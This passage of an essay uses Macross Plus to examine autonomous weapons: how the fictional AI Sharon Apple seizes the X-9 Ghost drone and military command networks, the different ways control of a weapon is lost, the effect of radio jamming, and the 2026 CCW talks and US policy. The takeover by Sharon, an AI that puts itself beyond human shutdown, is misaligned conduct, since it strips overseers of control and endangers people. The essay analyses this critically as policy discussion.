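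Kawamori's 2016 remark should also be read with some caution because he was looking back. At a 2024 round table in New York, reported in Comics Beat's *Anime NYC 24 Interview Looking Inside with Shoji Kawamori*, he said that when he made *Macross Plus* he never expected AI to develop so quickly, and that people then thought it would replace humans only in simple tasks. Outflying the best test pilots is not a simple task. He was talking about AI in creative work, so the two remarks don't directly contradict each other, but the later one makes it harder to credit him with a firm prediction about drones in 1994.

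Comics Beat also reports Kawamori saying that he wanted *Delta* to show humans and mecha collaborating. The fuller wording in Anime Corner's *Shoji Kawamori on Macross and More* makes clear that he meant teamwork in general, among the heroes, their enemies and even the aircraft, and was not arguing for mixed teams of pilots and unmanned jets.

His other comments on AI aren't about weapons. In 2020 he worried about how education could preserve people's humanity in an age of AI. In the 2023 interview with Ani-Gamers, he said that imagining the future had once come as naturally as breathing, but that after two or three years of extreme change he no longer knew what tomorrow would bring. Apart from the 2016 remark about drones, he seems to have said nothing publicly about real autonomous weapons, including whether anyone should build them.

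## Sharon Apple's control of the Ghost and the rules for autonomous weapons

### How Sharon takes the Ghost

The Ghost that Guld fights is no longer under its builders' command. The trouble starts when Marge Gueldoa, the lead scientist on the Sharon Apple project, uses his access to install a kind of chip that is already illegal in the story's world. During her concert in Macross City, Sharon hypnotises the audience and the staff of the *Macross*.

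According to Macross Compendium, Sharon controlled the central functions of the United Nations command (in the story, the UN is a world government with its own forces), including its communications. The entry doesn't explain why the Ghost followed her. It is simplest to suppose that she sent orders over channels the military's machines were already set up to obey, because she also captured the defences around Earth and a thirty-year-old warship. Engineers adapted the Ghost's AI from her data, but nothing suggests that those other systems run on an AI like hers. If she did take control this way, the Ghost, despite its autonomy, had a receiver that accepted orders and no good way to check who was sending them.

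### Error, seizure and bad orders

People often confuse several ways of losing control of a weapon. One is error, where the weapon or its crew attacks the wrong target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. In *Macross Plus*, the Ghost attacks the aircraft its controller wants it to attack, so this kind of error doesn't occur.

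An outsider can also seize control of a machine by sending it a signal that it accepts as genuine. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin made a small helicopter drone drop towards the ground by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals, without touching it or breaking into its computer.

A weapon can also work perfectly, over a secure link, for somebody with bad aims. Sharon's takeover involves both seizure and misuse, because she steals the Ghost and then uses it to protect herself while she holds a city in a trance and Myung prisoner. Marge caused Sharon's own change of character, so she did not go wrong by herself, though it might look that way. She was also a singer, not a weapon, when he changed her.

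Errors, seizure and misuse by a legitimate commander need different remedies. Better sensors and more testing reduce errors. Codes that prove who sent an order make seizure harder. Neither helps against a bad commander whose orders are genuine. The usual safeguards against that are other people, like a second officer who has to agree, a court afterwards, or a pilot who refuses. Isamu shows the drawback of relying on pilots, since he disobeys nearly everyone and steals a fighter. Engineers could try to build a weapon that judges its orders before following them, but it would then be deciding for itself whom to obey, which is already the military's problem with Sharon Apple.

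### The aftermath and the Galaxy fleet's drones

Accounts conflict on what the government did next. According to one popular plot summary, it banned all AI development, but according to the Compendium, it dropped only the X-9 and kept developing unmanned fighters.

The later stories fit the second version better. In *Macross Frontier*, a 2008 television series set in 2059, many unmanned Ghosts are in service. According to Macross Compendium's *AIF-9V Ghost*, the military's rules limited advanced autonomy like the X-9's. The Macross Galaxy, one of humanity's emigrant fleets, put similar functions into its own model anyway. When jamming cuts off instructions from the mothership, that model makes its own decisions and keeps fighting.

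The Galaxy fleet's drone has an official military designation, AIF-9V, so the central authorities evidently knew about it. Its airframe closely resembles the standard model's, and an inspector would learn little from the outside about what its software could do. Inspectors enforcing a real treaty would have the same problem. They can count missiles or measure a warhead, but a drone that waits for permission may differ from one that doesn't only in its code, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

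### What a radio link is worth

The Galaxy fleet had a real military reason for breaking the limits. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If an operator and an enemy jammer transmit with equal power through similar antennas, the jammer's signal reaches the aircraft stronger by a factor of

(distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

For a drone 200 kilometres from its operator and 20 kilometres from the jammer, the factor is 100. Directional antennas, satellite relays and rapid frequency changes recover much of this, but the link still tends to get worse as the drone approaches its target. In Ukraine, both sides have turned to small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, but a fighter can't trail such a cable.

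Designers therefore have to decide in advance what an aircraft does when the link fails. It can go home, which keeps a person in charge but lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link. It can finish attacking the targets that an operator has already picked. Or it can start choosing its own targets, as the Galaxy fleet's drones do.

An aircraft with no link would have been safe from Sharon in flight, though she might still have reached its software on the ground. But nobody could have recalled it if the war had ended or it was attacking the wrong people. The Galaxy fleet's design is worse than either extreme, because its drones take orders from the mothership but can also fight without them. Whoever captures the mothership controls the drones, and jamming the link won't stop them. In *Frontier*, the danger is the fleet's own leaders, who are plotting to seize power over the rest of humanity.

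Some limits work without a radio link. An onboard clock can end an attack after twenty minutes, and a map can keep the aircraft inside a set area, although false navigation signals might give it the wrong position. These limits reduce the harm from errors and lost links, but they do much less against a controller like Sharon, who could presumably reset them.

### Two years to draft an instrument

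No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war still apply to them. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that these weapons will "remain unregulated" for at least two more years. States disagree about whether the existing laws are enough.

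Countries took up the question of autonomous weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text in September, which gave the conference a definition to work from. The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The mandate doesn't settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

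*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, this had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. During the night, it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone.

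The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports him saying that the next stage should work out which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reprints a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. The mandate does go further than the experts' previous one, which was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can still block a binding text in 2028.

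### Who wants a treaty

Russia did the most to weaken the mandate. It held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and Løvold reports a rumour that its chief delegate had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR. The US government largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

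On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and the Red Cross wanted binding rules drafted in the same period. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). During the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control", and the ICRC regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down" and said that delay puts civilians at risk.

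Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different kinds of support. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states that wanted binding law at 98. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) puts it above 100. By September, more than 70 states supported using the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, 50 states signed a call for a strict mandate to negotiate. The Irish-led proposal behind the call would have given experts 25 days of meetings in 2027 to produce a draft.

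The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country has a veto there, and the majorities are much larger. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The official record, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives the full Assembly's vote on 1 December as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes show less support for a ban than they seem to, because the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations", and a state can vote for that without wanting a ban. Assembly resolutions of this kind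 are also not binding.

Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did so in 1997 and 2008, and got strong treaties that neither the United States nor Russia has joined. Their absence would leave a serious gap in a treaty on autonomous fighters, because they are among the few countries that can build them.

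### American policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input. The Air Force's promise that its new unmanned jets won't fire autonomously is therefore stricter than the directive, and a later administration could drop it without changing any law. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

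The United States has also discussed human control with China. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

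In the United States, the Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans; the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

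The court's worry has a parallel in *Macross Plus*, where the military builds a fighter around an entertainment company's AI and Marge, a scientist on that company's project, causes the disaster. The parallel is imperfect because Marge tampered in secret, while Anthropic openly asked for limits on how the military would use its model.

### The Ghost under the Red Cross's proposed bans

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under limits on their targets, on where and how long they operate, and on their use near civilians, with a human supervisor able to step in and switch them off. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should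 contain (ICRC, 2026).

The ban on unpredictable weapons is the harder one to apply to the Ghost. It did well in tests and simulated combat, but those results don't show that its builders could explain what it would do, and nothing in the printed data suggests that they could. They had also taken its AI from a system designed to stir an audience's emotions. This is reason to suspect that the Ghost is unpredictable, but not proof. The case against the Galaxy fleet's later drone is stronger because its computer learns for itself, so its behaviour could change after testing.

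On a plain reading, the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover the Ghost, a fighter that attacks other aircraft. A military jet is a legitimate target in war, and the proposal treats such objects differently from people on foot, even when someone is inside. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was "a moral red line". That objection applies as much to a pilot as to a soldier on foot, so the proposed ban is narrower than the principle behind it. It is narrower because navies already rely on automatic defences against missiles and aircraft, and few of their governments would sign a treaty that took them away.

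The Ghost most clearly fails the requirement for human supervision. Once Sharon holds the command network, no human can switch it off, and Guld has to destroy it with his own aircraft. It also fights over a city, where the Red Cross would not allow an autonomous weapon to operate. These rules would not have restrained Sharon, who isn't a state and had no intention of obeying the law, but they might have stopped General Gomez from building an aircraft she could use this way.

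### Civilians and legal responsibility

Civilians appear in *Macross Plus* mainly as Sharon's audience. The Ghost fights two military pilots in prototype fighters in a nearly empty sky, so it never has to tell civilians from military targets. Most of the present worry about autonomous weapons is about that distinction. NPR reports that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to the UN, and that semi-autonomous drones are also killing civilians in Ukraine and Gaza. People still control those drones remotely, so the deaths show that human control doesn't by itself protect civilians, not that autonomy is more dangerous.

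The weapons that worry campaigners are also much cheaper than the Ghost, a secret aircraft that only a government could afford. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make some autonomous weapons. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but are not yet widely used.

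The story also doesn't address who should be held responsible for what the Ghost does. Hinds thinks the commander remains responsible, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. That principle is hard to apply to the Ghost. Gomez pushed the aircraft through in secret, but he had lost command of it by the time it fought Guld. Marge fitted the chip, but he worked on a singer and didn't fire any weapons. Sharon gave the orders, but Isamu destroyed her computer the same night. The Compendium's entry on the Ghost doesn't mention a trial.
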